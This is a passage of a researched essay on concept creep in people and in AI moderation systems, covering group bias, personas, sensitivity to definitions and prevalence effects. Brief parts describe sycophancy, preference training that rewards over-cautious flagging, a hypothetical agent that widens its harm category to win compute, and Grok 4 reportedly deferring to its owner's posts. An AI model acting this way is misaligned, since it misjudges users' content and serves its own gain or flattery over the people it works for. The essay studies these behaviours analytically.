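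An organisation may choose annotators for reasons of its own. Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate speech datasets selected annotators for their liberal views. A company that wanted a wider category, perhaps to reassure advertisers, could recruit more sensitive annotators without changing the learning algorithm.

Motives influence classifiers through labels, as step 5 of the argument allows, but those motives belong to the annotators and the organisation. A classifier trained once on the labels of compassionate people will have a broad category of harm, but that category will keep widening only if someone keeps supplying labels that reflect wider concepts.

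### Group bias in language models

Language models can work from a written definition, so they need no annotators for a particular moderation task. Their judgements also do not simply match those of some group of people. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) gave four fairly small models posts from four moderation datasets and looked for labels that no human annotator had chosen for the same post. The larger models were more confident in these labels. All four models also differed more from some demographic groups than from others, which Lai and colleagues suggest comes from the text used in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict words.

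That text contains a lot of group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reproduce it. They had each of 77 models write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used another program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They defined ingroup solidarity as "we" sentences being positive more often than "they" sentences, and outgroup hostility as "they" sentences being negative more often than "we" sentences.

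Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases "We are" and "They are", 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. The odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are". In samples of human writing from collections used for pretraining, the figures were 68 and 70 per cent. Most of the models did not differ from the human average by a statistically significant amount.

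Hu and colleagues then tested whether the training data caused the bias. They trained several small models further on Twitter posts by American Democrats and Republicans. Before this training, the odds of a sentence being positive were 86 per cent higher for "we" sentences than for "they" sentences. Afterwards, they were 361 per cent higher. The odds of a sentence being negative were 83 per cent higher for "they" sentences before the training and 550 per cent higher afterwards. One model trained on Republican posts generated the phrase "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the same model trained on Democratic posts described the other side as "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

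When Hu and colleagues instead removed both the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the partisan posts before training, the smallest version of GPT-2 ended up about as biased as it had been originally, or less so.

This is strong evidence for imitation. The same starting weights can produce a model that writes like a partisan of either party, depending on the posts used to train it, and there is no sign that the model favored one party beforehand. The training also followed the usual rule, under which a language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the next word, so hostile completions lower the loss when the posts are hostile.

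However, the experiment measured the tone of sentences, not the breadth of a category. A model that writes rudely about "them" may or may not count more of their behaviour as abuse. Testing that would require giving the model descriptions of the same borderline act by members of different groups and comparing how it classifies each case.

### Motivated reasoning and assigned personas

Group loyalty affects people's judgement partly through motivated reasoning, which means treating evidence in a way that leads to a conclusion one already wants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this in ten models by repeating four political experiments originally run on 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, researchers asked Americans for their opinion of an energy law. Participants who were told that they would later have to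 justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information, motivational prompts and questions.

Pate and colleagues compared average human and model answers across the conditions of each experiment using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match. Models often declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four experiments. Of the 22 comparisons that remained, three showed a significant positive correlation, and the highest was 0.53. They regard none of these as strong.

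The result suggests that telling a model to justify its party affiliation does not affect it the way it affects a party member, which is unsurprising if the model belongs to no party. A prompt might make up for this by giving the model a persona, which is a description of a person to imitate. Pate and colleagues report that earlier studies found behaviour resembling motivated reasoning in models with personas. But when they repeated one of their four experiments with personas that matched the original participants' demographics, the models still did not reproduce the human pattern.

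The evidence on personas is therefore mixed. The models were mostly small and inexpensive, and a poor match with people could also reflect poor imitation, so the evidence does not rule out that some models reason towards conclusions they favour.

A persona can change a model's answers, though sometimes in ways that have little to do with the motives of the people described. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports tests in which ChatGPT answered reasoning questions as a physically disabled person. Its scores were on average 33 per cent lower than when it answered as an able-bodied person. Disabled people have no motive to fail such tests, and the model was reproducing a prejudice about them.

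In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a harm category directly by asking two older models whether posts were hateful, sometimes after telling the model to suppose it was a person of a certain ethnicity or other background. The personas changed some of the verdicts, and so did made-up percentages of people who had labelled the post hateful.

A person who follows the majority in this way might be seeking approval, but the models had no approval to gain. Their verdicts depended on the sentence in the prompt. The persona and the percentage are part of the context c defined earlier, so the category returns to its previous extent when the operator removes them. If an operator puts the same persona into every prompt, the category stays broader or narrower but does not keep widening.

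Models may also be poor at understanding the motive closest to group loyalty. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of models on 600 questions about what people in various situations would want or do. The models had particular difficulty with love and belonging, and tended to expect people to be more rational and idealistic than they are. But the test covered reasoning about other people's motives, and a system could in principle have a motive that it reasons about badly.

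### Rewards for caution and agreement

Companies usually train chatbots further by having people rate or compare their answers, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. This training rewards human approval, which is closer to a motive than matching labels is. If raters prefer answers that take every complaint seriously, the model may learn to call more behaviour abusive.

Preference training can also exaggerate what raters want. A classifier trained on ordinary labels gives a score close to the share of annotators who chose 1. If training instead maximises approval, and 60 per cent of raters prefer a warning about a certain kind of message, the most rewarding policy is to give the warning every time. Developers usually limit this by penalising large departures from the model as it was before this training.

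A model that has learned to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy, would call a partner's behaviour abusive when the person complaining described it and acceptable when the partner did, so its category could widen or narrow depending on the user. A reward for caution would instead consistently favour a wider category, as would penalising misses more heavily than false alarms. But the widening would stop once the model had adapted to the raters' preferences, unless those preferences changed.

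The available evidence does not show that preference training strengthens group loyalty. Hu and colleagues found less ingroup solidarity and less outgroup hostility in preference-trained models than in comparable models without it. But they had to give the preference-trained models a different prompt, and for some models the prompt alone changed the results. Significant ingroup bias also remained, which they suggest may be connected with sycophancy.

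Lai and colleagues cite earlier work finding that language models tend to label texts as offensive or abusive. Preference training that rewards caution would explain this, but so might the pretraining text or the wording of the instructions. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same model's labels before and after preference training, using the same posts and prompt.

A learned habit of caution is not in itself a motive. The reward explains why the model acquired the habit, but the model may flag a message without expecting approval. The habit would become a motive in the relevant sense if the model flagged more messages when it could expect approval than when it could not.

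### What would an operative motive look like?

Suppose a company runs a forum with an AI agent that removes harmful messages, and gives the agent more computing time when it finds more of them. If extra computing time helps the agent pursue some goal, then widening the category of harm also serves that goal. A researcher could test whether the agent acts on this motive by running two copies with the same weights, definition of harm and messages, and tying computing time to the number of findings for only one copy. If the motive affects its judgments, that copy would count more borderline messages as harmful.

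Further changes to the set-up would help to tell such a motive from an imitated one.

| Change | If the motive is imitated | If the motive is operative |
|---|---|---|
| Remove biased text from the training data | The bias shrinks | The bias may remain, if the goal has another source |
| Replace the persona in the prompt | The verdicts change with the persona | The verdicts continue to serve the same goal |
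| Reward a narrower category | No change, unless the prompt or data suggest one | The category narrows |
| Repeat the task with the data and prompt fixed | No steady trend | The category keeps widening while this pays |

Hu and colleagues' results fit the middle column for training data, and Masud and colleagues' results fit it for prompts. Neither group gave a model a goal that a wider category would serve, so their experiments could not have revealed an operative motive of this kind. Pate and colleagues tried to motivate their models, but only with text, and the models had nothing to gain from either conclusion.

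Such an experiment would be hard to interpret if the agent knew about the reward. Human writing contains many stories of officials who exaggerate a problem to protect their budgets, and a model that reads about its own budget might imitate them. Researchers could reduce this risk by letting the agent discover the connection through experience and by checking whether the effect persisted under different descriptions of its role. If it did, and the category kept widening each round, the forum's users would be affected in the same way even if the motive had begun as imitation.

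## Does cultural change have a counterpart in machine learning?

People learn most of their vocabulary from one another, so they can end up with a wider concept without any motive for widening it. Someone who joins an office where everyone calls exclusion "bullying" will probably soon do the same. A close counterpart in machine learning would be a process in which changes in usage alter a model's category without anyone deciding that it should change.

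### How a wider concept spreads among people

The process starts when some speakers apply a word to a case that others would leave out. Listeners may copy them, ignore them or object. After an objection such as "that's not bullying, that's just rudeness", both sides have to explain what the new case has in common with the old ones, and speakers abandon some extensions as a result. Professions write the accepted extensions into diagnostic criteria, training courses and complaints procedures, and the law may follow. England and Wales, for example, made controlling or coercive behaviour in intimate and family relationships a crime in 2015, which gave legal force to an idea of domestic abuse that does not require physical violence.

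*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, both of which leave room for such change. A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague if a single meaning has no exact boundary, as with "tall". Horizontal creep draws mainly on a term's ambiguity, and vertical creep on its vagueness.

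Institutions can also slow changes in a concept's meaning. Once a court has interpreted a term, precedent constrains later courts, so an early ruling may fix the term's meaning for decades. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how some judges therefore decide only the dispute in front of them and avoid general pronouncements. Courts may also decline to rule while a controversy is still developing.

### Looping effects

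The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things because people can respond to the classification. He called this the looping effect. In one of his examples, patients who learned of the diagnosis of multiple personality disorder came to understand and present their distress in its terms, and clinicians then revised their description of the disorder to fit these patients. The cycle that Pisl and colleagues describe, in which awareness campaigns encourage people to see ordinary distress as illness, is a loop of this kind.

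Harm concepts are especially open to looping because they classify people as victims and perpetrators. An employee who learns that workplace bullying includes exclusion may reinterpret an old experience as bullying and report it. Researchers then find more cases of exclusion and give it more space in the next version of their questionnaire.

Authors can respond to the scores a filter gives their messages, though the messages themselves can't. Users of video platforms write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they expect filters to catch "kill". If developers label the new messages and retrain the filter, it will flag a word it used to allow. The learned category will then contain more kinds of input, but nobody's concept of violence or suicide will have widened. The process would be closer to Hacking's loop if users whose jokes a filter removed began to regard such jokes as harassment and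 later labelled them that way as annotators. In both cases, people respond to the filter, and their responses then change it through retraining.

### New text, new annotators and new policies

Cultural change can reach a model in three main ways. Developers can train on more recent text, collect labels from more recent annotators, or rewrite the policy that the annotators or the model apply.

Changes in how people use a word reach a language model late, partly because developers train it on many years of writing, most of which may use "trauma" or "bullying" in the older sense. Developers also stop collecting text some time before they release the model, and operators may keep using it for years afterwards.

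Labels can lag behind opinion for the same reason. Suppose a company collects equal numbers of labels in 2020 and 2025 for messages in which pupils agree not to sit with a classmate. In 2020, 30 per cent of annotators call these messages bullying, and in 2025, 60 per cent do. A model trained on both sets will score the messages at about 0.45, the average of the two. With a threshold of 0.5, it will not flag them, although most current annotators would. If the company drops the 2020 labels and retrains, the score rises to about 0.6 and the model flags the messages. If opinion changed at a steady rate, it passed 50 per cent in 2023, but the model's category changes only when the company retrains without the old labels, which it may do years later or not at all.

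A revised policy takes effect fastest if the filter is a language model given a written definition, since the operator can replace the definition in an afternoon. If the filter is a trained classifier, annotators must first relabel examples under the new policy.

The changes therefore arrive in steps. A company that retrains every night on new labels can make the steps small enough to look like a smooth trend, but it still has to collect those labels and decide to use them. It can also keep an old version of the model or adopt a narrower definition than the public uses. No one has this kind of control over the speakers of a language, so somebody who dislikes the wider use of "trauma" can only argue against it.

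A model that searches the web before it answers is an important exception. It has current usage in its context, so its category can follow culture with little delay and without an update. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts when users asked about divisive political topics and treated his views as guidance. If a moderation system did something similar with the word "abuse", the category could change whenever the search results did, without the developer choosing anything beyond allowing the searches.

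### How closely do models follow a definition?

The speed of a policy change matters only if models apply the definitions they receive. Three studies from 2026 tested whether they do. The one that compared models with people found that the models' judgements usually depended on the wording more than people's did.

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Each kind had three competing definitions, each in a short and a long version, for 24 in total. The definitions of linguistic bias, for example, covered loaded word choice, grammar that hides who did something, and demeaning labels, respectively. Each participant saw one definition per kind of bias and rated six of the 300 articles. Four language models rated every article under every definition.

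The table shows how far the average rating moved between the two definitions that differed most.

| Rater | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

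A change of definition moved the models' ratings about 1.3 to 4 times as far as it moved people's, except for Llama's ratings of gender bias. Llama gave nearly every article the lowest possible rating for gender bias, so its average had little room to move. Longer versions of the same definition made little difference to people's ratings. For three of the four kinds of bias, the choice of definition mattered most for articles with middling ratings, and concept creep also happens among borderline cases.

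Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, so a definition of one type also makes them think of neighbouring types, while models apply the wording more literally. They did not test this explanation separately, but it would affect how concepts gradually widen. An annotator whose guide restricts bullying to repeated acts may still flag one very cruel message because it resembles the bullying she knows. If enough annotators do this, and newcomers learn from their decisions, the group's concept can widen while the guide stays the same. A model that follows the guide more literally will admit fewer of these cases, and the number won't grow over time. A fixed definition should therefore keep a model's category more stable than a group's, but a revised definition will change the model's category further, and all at once.

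Revising a written definition can abruptly change which cases a model puts in a category. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, decided in its 2024 guidelines to stop counting labour strikes and the pickets of striking workers. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same 3,249 texts under the 2021 and 2024 definitions. The share labelled as protests fell from 68.6 to 61.3 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent with Qwen 3.6 27B, and from 72.0 to 70.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. For example, all three models counted dozens of nurses picketing a hospital as a protest under the old definition, but none did under the new one. Nearly all the labels that changed did so in line with the stricter rule. With Gemma, 264 texts left the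 category and 10 entered it. A revision that added strikes would presumably widen the category just as abruptly.

Rewording a definition can also change a category by accident. In the same study, Mamaev and colleagues compared 25 definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, hate speech and fake news. They measured how often a model's labels differed between two competing definitions (definition sensitivity) and between two wordings of the same definition (the paraphrase floor). For every concept and model, definition sensitivity was 1.8 to 7 times the floor. Excluding Sonnet's labels for fake news, where the model often gave a whole batch of texts the same label, definition sensitivity ranged from 2.9 to 53.7 per cent and the floor from 1.4 to 15.2 per cent.

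A company that rewrites its policy every few months, only to make it clearer, may change a noticeable share of its labels each time. This could cause gradual, unintended drift. But there is no obvious reason clearer wording should usually widen a category, so the accidental changes might largely cancel out.

Hate speech had the lowest definition sensitivity of the six concepts, at 2.9 to 5 per cent, partly because the models found very little of it in the texts under any definition. Models may also have a fixed concept of harm that a definition does not easily change, and a study of content moderation supports this.

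Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models separate criteria for openly offensive language, the author's harmful intent, and practical instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it violates only the criterion on intent. Llama 3.1 70B judged that it also violated the criterion on instructions.

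Zhang and colleagues looked at all the texts for which the criteria on intent and instructions required opposite verdicts. The models got both verdicts right in 6 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Random guessing would get both right in 25 per cent. The correct verdicts were derived from another model's scores by fixed rules. In a check on 200 texts, the majority verdict of five human annotators matched the model-derived verdict for 84 per cent of texts on intent and 98 per cent on instructions. Errors in the model-derived verdicts therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

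These results are compatible with those of Wessel and colleagues, because a model's average ratings can shift a lot when the definition changes even if the model still misjudges many individual texts. Topic may also matter. Developers train chatbots extensively to avoid harmful content and much less to recognise grammatical bias, which might give chatbots a stronger general concept of harm. If so, models would follow definitions least closely for the concepts that creep in people. This would make revising a policy less effective, but it would not gradually widen the models' concepts, because their weights would stay the same.

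### Conventions in groups of models

In all of these studies, each model judged texts on its own. Human concepts change when people talk to each other, so the strongest candidate for a counterpart to cultural change is a group of interacting models.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes experiments with groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

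The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models this took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when an agent made its first choice.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how a group can acquire a bias that its members lack. In Llama 3.1 70B, agents' first choices were almost even, with 51 per cent for M. In the third game, agents that had failed with Q and then M chose M 55 per cent of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, agents that had failed with M and then Q would have chosen Q equally often, but they chose M 85 per cent of the time. As agents met others with longer histories, M succeeded more often, and the group moved towards it.

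If a group of moderation agents were choosing between a narrow and a broad reading of "abuse" instead of between Q and M, they could adopt the broad reading even though no agent preferred it at the start and no developer asked for it. This is the closest example in this section to cultural change in people.

Even a small faction could bring this about. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and counted how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. They cite an earlier experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Sunstein's opprobrium entrepreneurs similarly keep using a word in the wider sense until others follow.

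However, agreeing on a letter is very different from widening a category. Any letter would work equally well, but the content of a borderline message may favour one verdict. The agents also earned points for agreeing, which moderation systems may not. Their convention existed only in the records of past games, so deleting the records would remove it. Once the groups had a convention, they kept to it, whereas concept creep continues over decades. Ashery and colleagues used only arbitrary letters and left conventions about gender, race and other social categories to future work.

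Transmission chains are a second way to study culture in models. They work like the children's game of telephone, in which each player passes on what the last one said. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains with 20 texts written by people. At each of 50 steps, a model had to rephrase the previous text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They used six models and ran five chains for each combination of model, task and starting text.

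They measured each text's toxicity, among other properties, and fitted a line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text towards the same value, I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. Suppose I is 0.04 and s is 0.2. A text with a toxicity of 0.8 would fall to 0.20 after one chain and 0.08 after a second, then approach 0.05. The closer s is to 0, the stronger the attraction.

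In the actual chains, toxicity quickly fell to nearly 0, and its attractors were stronger than those for the texts' length, difficulty or positive tone. Open-ended tasks produced stronger attraction than rephrasing. Additional training to follow instructions also seemed to strengthen toxicity's attractors.

The chains changed the texts but not the toxicity detector that scored them, so they provide no direct evidence about the boundary of a harm category. If anything, they suggest an effect in the other direction. When several models summarise a harassment complaint one after another, the last version may sound milder than the original, and a filter with a fixed boundary may then let it through. Perez and colleagues cite an earlier chain experiment in which models, like people, tended to preserve information about threats. This could keep danger prominent in what models pass on, but that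 experiment did not measure what the models counted as dangerous either.

Neither line of research has shown a harm category widening. A direct test would let agents moderate borderline messages and read one another's verdicts, and would regularly check each agent on a fixed set of messages with an unchanged definition. The instructions would need careful control because asking agents to be vigilant could itself cause widening. In its version of the telephone game, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) included a condition that removed every instruction about accuracy and told agents only to relay the message. A moderation experiment could similarly include a condition that never asks agents to agree or to be cautious.

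### Do language models end the dispute?

Language models might also affect how human concepts change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a term has several legitimate meanings, a model often applies only one, and so bypasses the debate through which people would normally settle on a meaning. They call this ambiguity collapse. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" screened its catalogue with ChatGPT instead of reviewing each book by hand. A yes or no from the model hides that some books, such as the Bible, are borderline cases.

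People and institutions routinely settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three respects. Very many people consult the same few models. They may treat a polished answer as final, where they would argue with a friend's opinion. They also usually have no formal way to appeal the answer, as they could a court's ruling. A meaning can then become locked in, for example when researchers use a model to label posts as toxic and others treat those labels as the truth. If every model also chose the same meaning, alternatives would gradually disappear.

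Applied to concept creep, the argument implies that harm concepts would stop widening or narrowing. Someone who wanted to call a new kind of behaviour abuse would find the question already settled and people no longer open to persuasion.

The argument is conceptual, and some of the evidence that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite counts against it. Different models contain different implicit definitions of hate speech. In another experiment, several independently trained models applied the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its models, and they disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85 per cent of scenarios. People who consult different models might therefore come to mean different things by the same word, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise as a separate risk.

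Research on writing style further supports the idea that models make people's language more alike. In *Language models and language change*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott reviews an experiment in which people wrote essays with suggestions from InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Their essays resembled one another more than essays written without help. He also describes a rise in words such as "delves" in scientific abstracts after the release of ChatGPT, and similar trends in podcasts and academic talks. The trends in speech suggest that people may be adopting the vocabulary themselves. But people can copy a word more easily than they can adopt a new view of what it covers, and these studies did not examine concepts of harm.

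Lock-in would also last only as long as the models stayed the same. When a developer releases a new model or revises its principles, the answers can change for millions of users at once. If people did learn what counts as abuse from chatbots, their own concepts might also change in steps that follow the developers' releases.

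## Why do people widen a category when its instances become rare?

Motives and cultural change both involve other people, such as someone to protect, a group to please or speakers to copy. But Levari and colleagues showed in seven experiments that a person alone at a computer, with nothing to gain from a wider category, can also widen one in a single sitting. This effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, seems to require only a series of items and someone to judge them, so it looks like the easiest of the proposed causes of concept creep to reproduce in a machine.

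### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, 50 per cent of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, fell to 40, 28 and then 16 per cent over the next 150, and stayed at 6 per cent for the remaining 650. The students received no feedback on their answers.

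When the share of blue dots stayed the same, students were as likely to call a dot of a given colour blue at the end as at the beginning. When blue dots became rarer, students became more likely to call mid-range dots blue, including shades they had earlier called not blue.

The other experiments varied this design. All 342 participants whose data Levari and colleagues analysed were Harvard students.

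| Experiment | Task | Participants analysed | Trials | Prevalence | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% in steps | Widened |
| 2 | The same, after a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% in steps | Widened |
| 3 | The same, with instructions or payment to be consistent | 91 | 800 | 50% to 6% in steps | Widened |
| 4 | The same, with a gradual or a sudden decline | 37 | 800 | 50% to 6%, in steps or at once | Widened equally |
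| 5 | The same, with blue dots becoming more common | 22 | 1,000 | 6% to 50% in steps | Narrowed |
| 6 | Is this face a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% in steps | Widened |
| 7 | Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% in steps | Widened |

The last experiment comes closest to content moderation, since students read short research proposals and decided whether to reject them. Levari and colleagues wrote 381 proposals, had online workers rate how acceptable each was, and kept 273. In one of the 80 ambiguous proposals, researchers give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. One of the 80 unethical proposals involves asking people to lick frozen human faeces. For one group of students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third in the first 96 trials to about 4 per cent in the last 72. By then, this group was rejecting more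 of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while a group for whom the share stayed the same was not.

When blue dots became more common, students stopped calling some borderline dots blue. The boundary can therefore move in either direction. If this process contributes to concept creep, a return of serious violence should make people's concepts of harm narrower again.

### Warnings, instructions and payment

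People seem to widen a category even when they know its instances are becoming rare, so a failure to notice the change doesn't fully explain the widening. Levari and colleagues told some students that blue dots would become less common, and those students still widened the category. Students also widened it when the share of blue dots fell suddenly, from 50 to 6 per cent between one dot and the next.

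In the third experiment, some students were told to try to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. Others got the same instruction and were told that the five most consistent participants would receive $10. The category widened in both groups. In the statistical model, the coefficient for the change relative to the stable group was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus seems to have weakened the effect without removing it, while the instruction alone was associated with a somewhat larger effect. The bonus was small and most participants could not expect to win it, so the experiment is weak evidence about how consistent a professional with a job at stake could be.

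### Judging by range and rank

One explanation for these results is much older than the experiments. In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have recently seen, and partly by its rank among them:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement, from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where x is its severity. F is its rank, roughly the share of recent items that are milder. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, determines how much range counts relative to rank.

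If recent messages are spread evenly over a severity scale from 0 to 10, a message with a severity of 5 is halfway up the range (R = 0.5) and half of the others are milder (F = 0.5). With w = 0.5, J is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If serious messages then become rare, so that 90 per cent of messages are milder than this one, F rises to 0.9. R stays at 0.5 because an occasional 10 still appears, so J rises to 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7. Someone who calls a message harmful when J exceeds 0.6 would not have called this one harmful before, but would now.

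A few much worse messages would make it look milder again. If they extended the range to 20 while the rank stayed at 0.9, R would fall to 0.25 and J to 0.125 + 0.45 = 0.575, just below the cut-off.

The boundary on the severity scale, where J reaches 0.6, moves in the same way. It is at 6 when messages are spread evenly. It falls to about 4.3 when 90 per cent of messages are spread evenly between 0 and 5 and the rest between 5 and 10. If the most serious tenth instead runs from 5 to 20, the boundary rises back to about 5.9.

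The person in this example has used a cut-off of 0.6 throughout. People who judge by range and rank can apply the same standard every time and still give different answers about the same item, which might be why instructions to be consistent did not help. Levari and colleagues similarly suggest that the brain computes the value of most things by comparison, and that people may have needed constant concepts only recently in evolutionary terms.

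In the first experiment with dots, the range stayed the same because very blue dots still appeared now and then, but the ranks changed. A dot exactly in the middle of the range had half of the other dots on its purple side at the start and 94 per cent at the end. With w at 0.5, J for this dot would rise from 0.5 to 0.72.

If changes in rank cause the widening, adding more extreme items should counteract it. Levari tested this in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022) and found that a wider range of items reduced or removed the effect. This is better evidence for the theory than a good fit to the original data would be, because the theory predicted which change to the items would counteract the effect.

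### The influence of the previous item and answer

Wilson proposed a rival account in 2018, in which concepts shift because each judgement depends on the items and answers just before it. Wilson measured these sequential effects while prevalence stayed constant and used them to predict how much people would widen a category when its instances became rare. The effects accounted for the widening in judgements of dots, faces and research proposals.

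Sequential effects can work in two directions. Contrast pushes a judgement away from earlier items, so a borderline dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. Assimilation pulls a judgement towards earlier answers, so someone who has just said "not blue" ten times is more likely to say it again. A simplified model shows how they combine:

evidence for "blue" = x − a × (average recent colour) + b × (average recent answer)

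Colours run from −1 (very purple) to 1 (very blue), answers are −1 (not blue) or 1 (blue), and the person answers "blue" when the evidence is above 0. When half of the dots are blue, the average colour and the average answer are both about 0, and so is the boundary. When only 6 per cent are blue, the average colour is about −0.44 and the average answer about −0.88. If the contrast weight a is 0.5 and the assimilation weight b is 0.1, contrast adds 0.22 to the evidence and assimilation subtracts 0.09. The boundary moves to −0.13, so some slightly purple dots now count as blue. If b is 0.25 instead, the two effects cancel out and the category stays the same.

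*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports that older people widened their categories less than younger people did, for both colours and ethical judgements. A larger b may explain part of this difference, because in a computational model, part of it came from older people's stronger tendency to repeat their answers.

Ordinary prevalence experiments cannot easily distinguish the two accounts, because making blue dots rare changes both the ranks and the recent average. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two replications with colours. Range-frequency theory predicted the size and timing of the shift, but so did a model in which people keep adjusting their criterion. Levari's experiment with a wider range favours range-frequency theory, although contrast with an extremely blue dot would also make the next few dots look less blue.

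In the same work on colours, people also rated how similar items were, without categorising them. Their ratings changed when 90 per cent of the items came from one category. This suggests that context can affect how items look to people, and not only which answer they choose.

### How feedback reverses the effect

Whether people find out if they were right can reverse the direction of the change, but neither range-frequency theory nor Wilson's account includes this factor. Long before the experiments with dots, psychologists knew that people often miss rare targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Most of this low-prevalence effect comes from people demanding more evidence before they say that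 a target is present, which narrows the category.

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) examined the two opposite findings together. People classified items from a single continuum, such as colours from purple to blue or shapes from round to sharp, with or without feedback after each answer. Those who received feedback reliably narrowed the rare category, while those who received none tended to widen it, though less consistently.

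Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback leads people to balance their misses (instances they fail to flag) against their false alarms (other items they flag wrongly). Suppose someone judges 100 messages, missing 20 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the harmless ones. If half of the messages are harmful, this produces 10 misses and 10 false alarms. If only 20 are harmful, it produces 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The person now hears mostly about false alarms, so they become stricter about what counts as harmful. With the same ability to tell the messages apart, they could wrongly flag only 9 per cent of the harmless messages if they missed 37 per cent of the harmful ones, making about 7 errors of each kind.

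Narrowing the category reduces the total number of errors from 20 to fewer than 15, so it makes sense if all errors are equally bad. It makes less sense if a miss means an undetected cancer or a death threat that nobody acts on.

Researchers usually measure the change by the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of instances that a person correctly flags, and z converts each rate into units of standard deviation. A higher c means the person is more reluctant to flag anything. In the example, c rises from 0 to about 0.5.

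Without feedback, people can learn about prevalence only from the items and their own answers. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, point out that someone who keeps saying "no" could conclude either that instances are rare or that they are saying "no" too often. A person who suspects the second may start saying "yes" to borderline cases. Another explanation for the widening is therefore that people correct for strictness they wrongly suspect in themselves.

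But it cannot easily explain the experiment with the warning. Those students widened the category even though they knew that blue dots would become rarer and had no reason to worry about saying "not blue" more often. By contrast, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an experiment in which people who knew the exact prevalence of abnormal blood cells narrowed the category even without feedback. The difference may be that a precise figure is more useful than a general warning, or that blood cells, unlike borderline colours, have a correct classification.

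### Skin lesions, blood cells and fake identity cards

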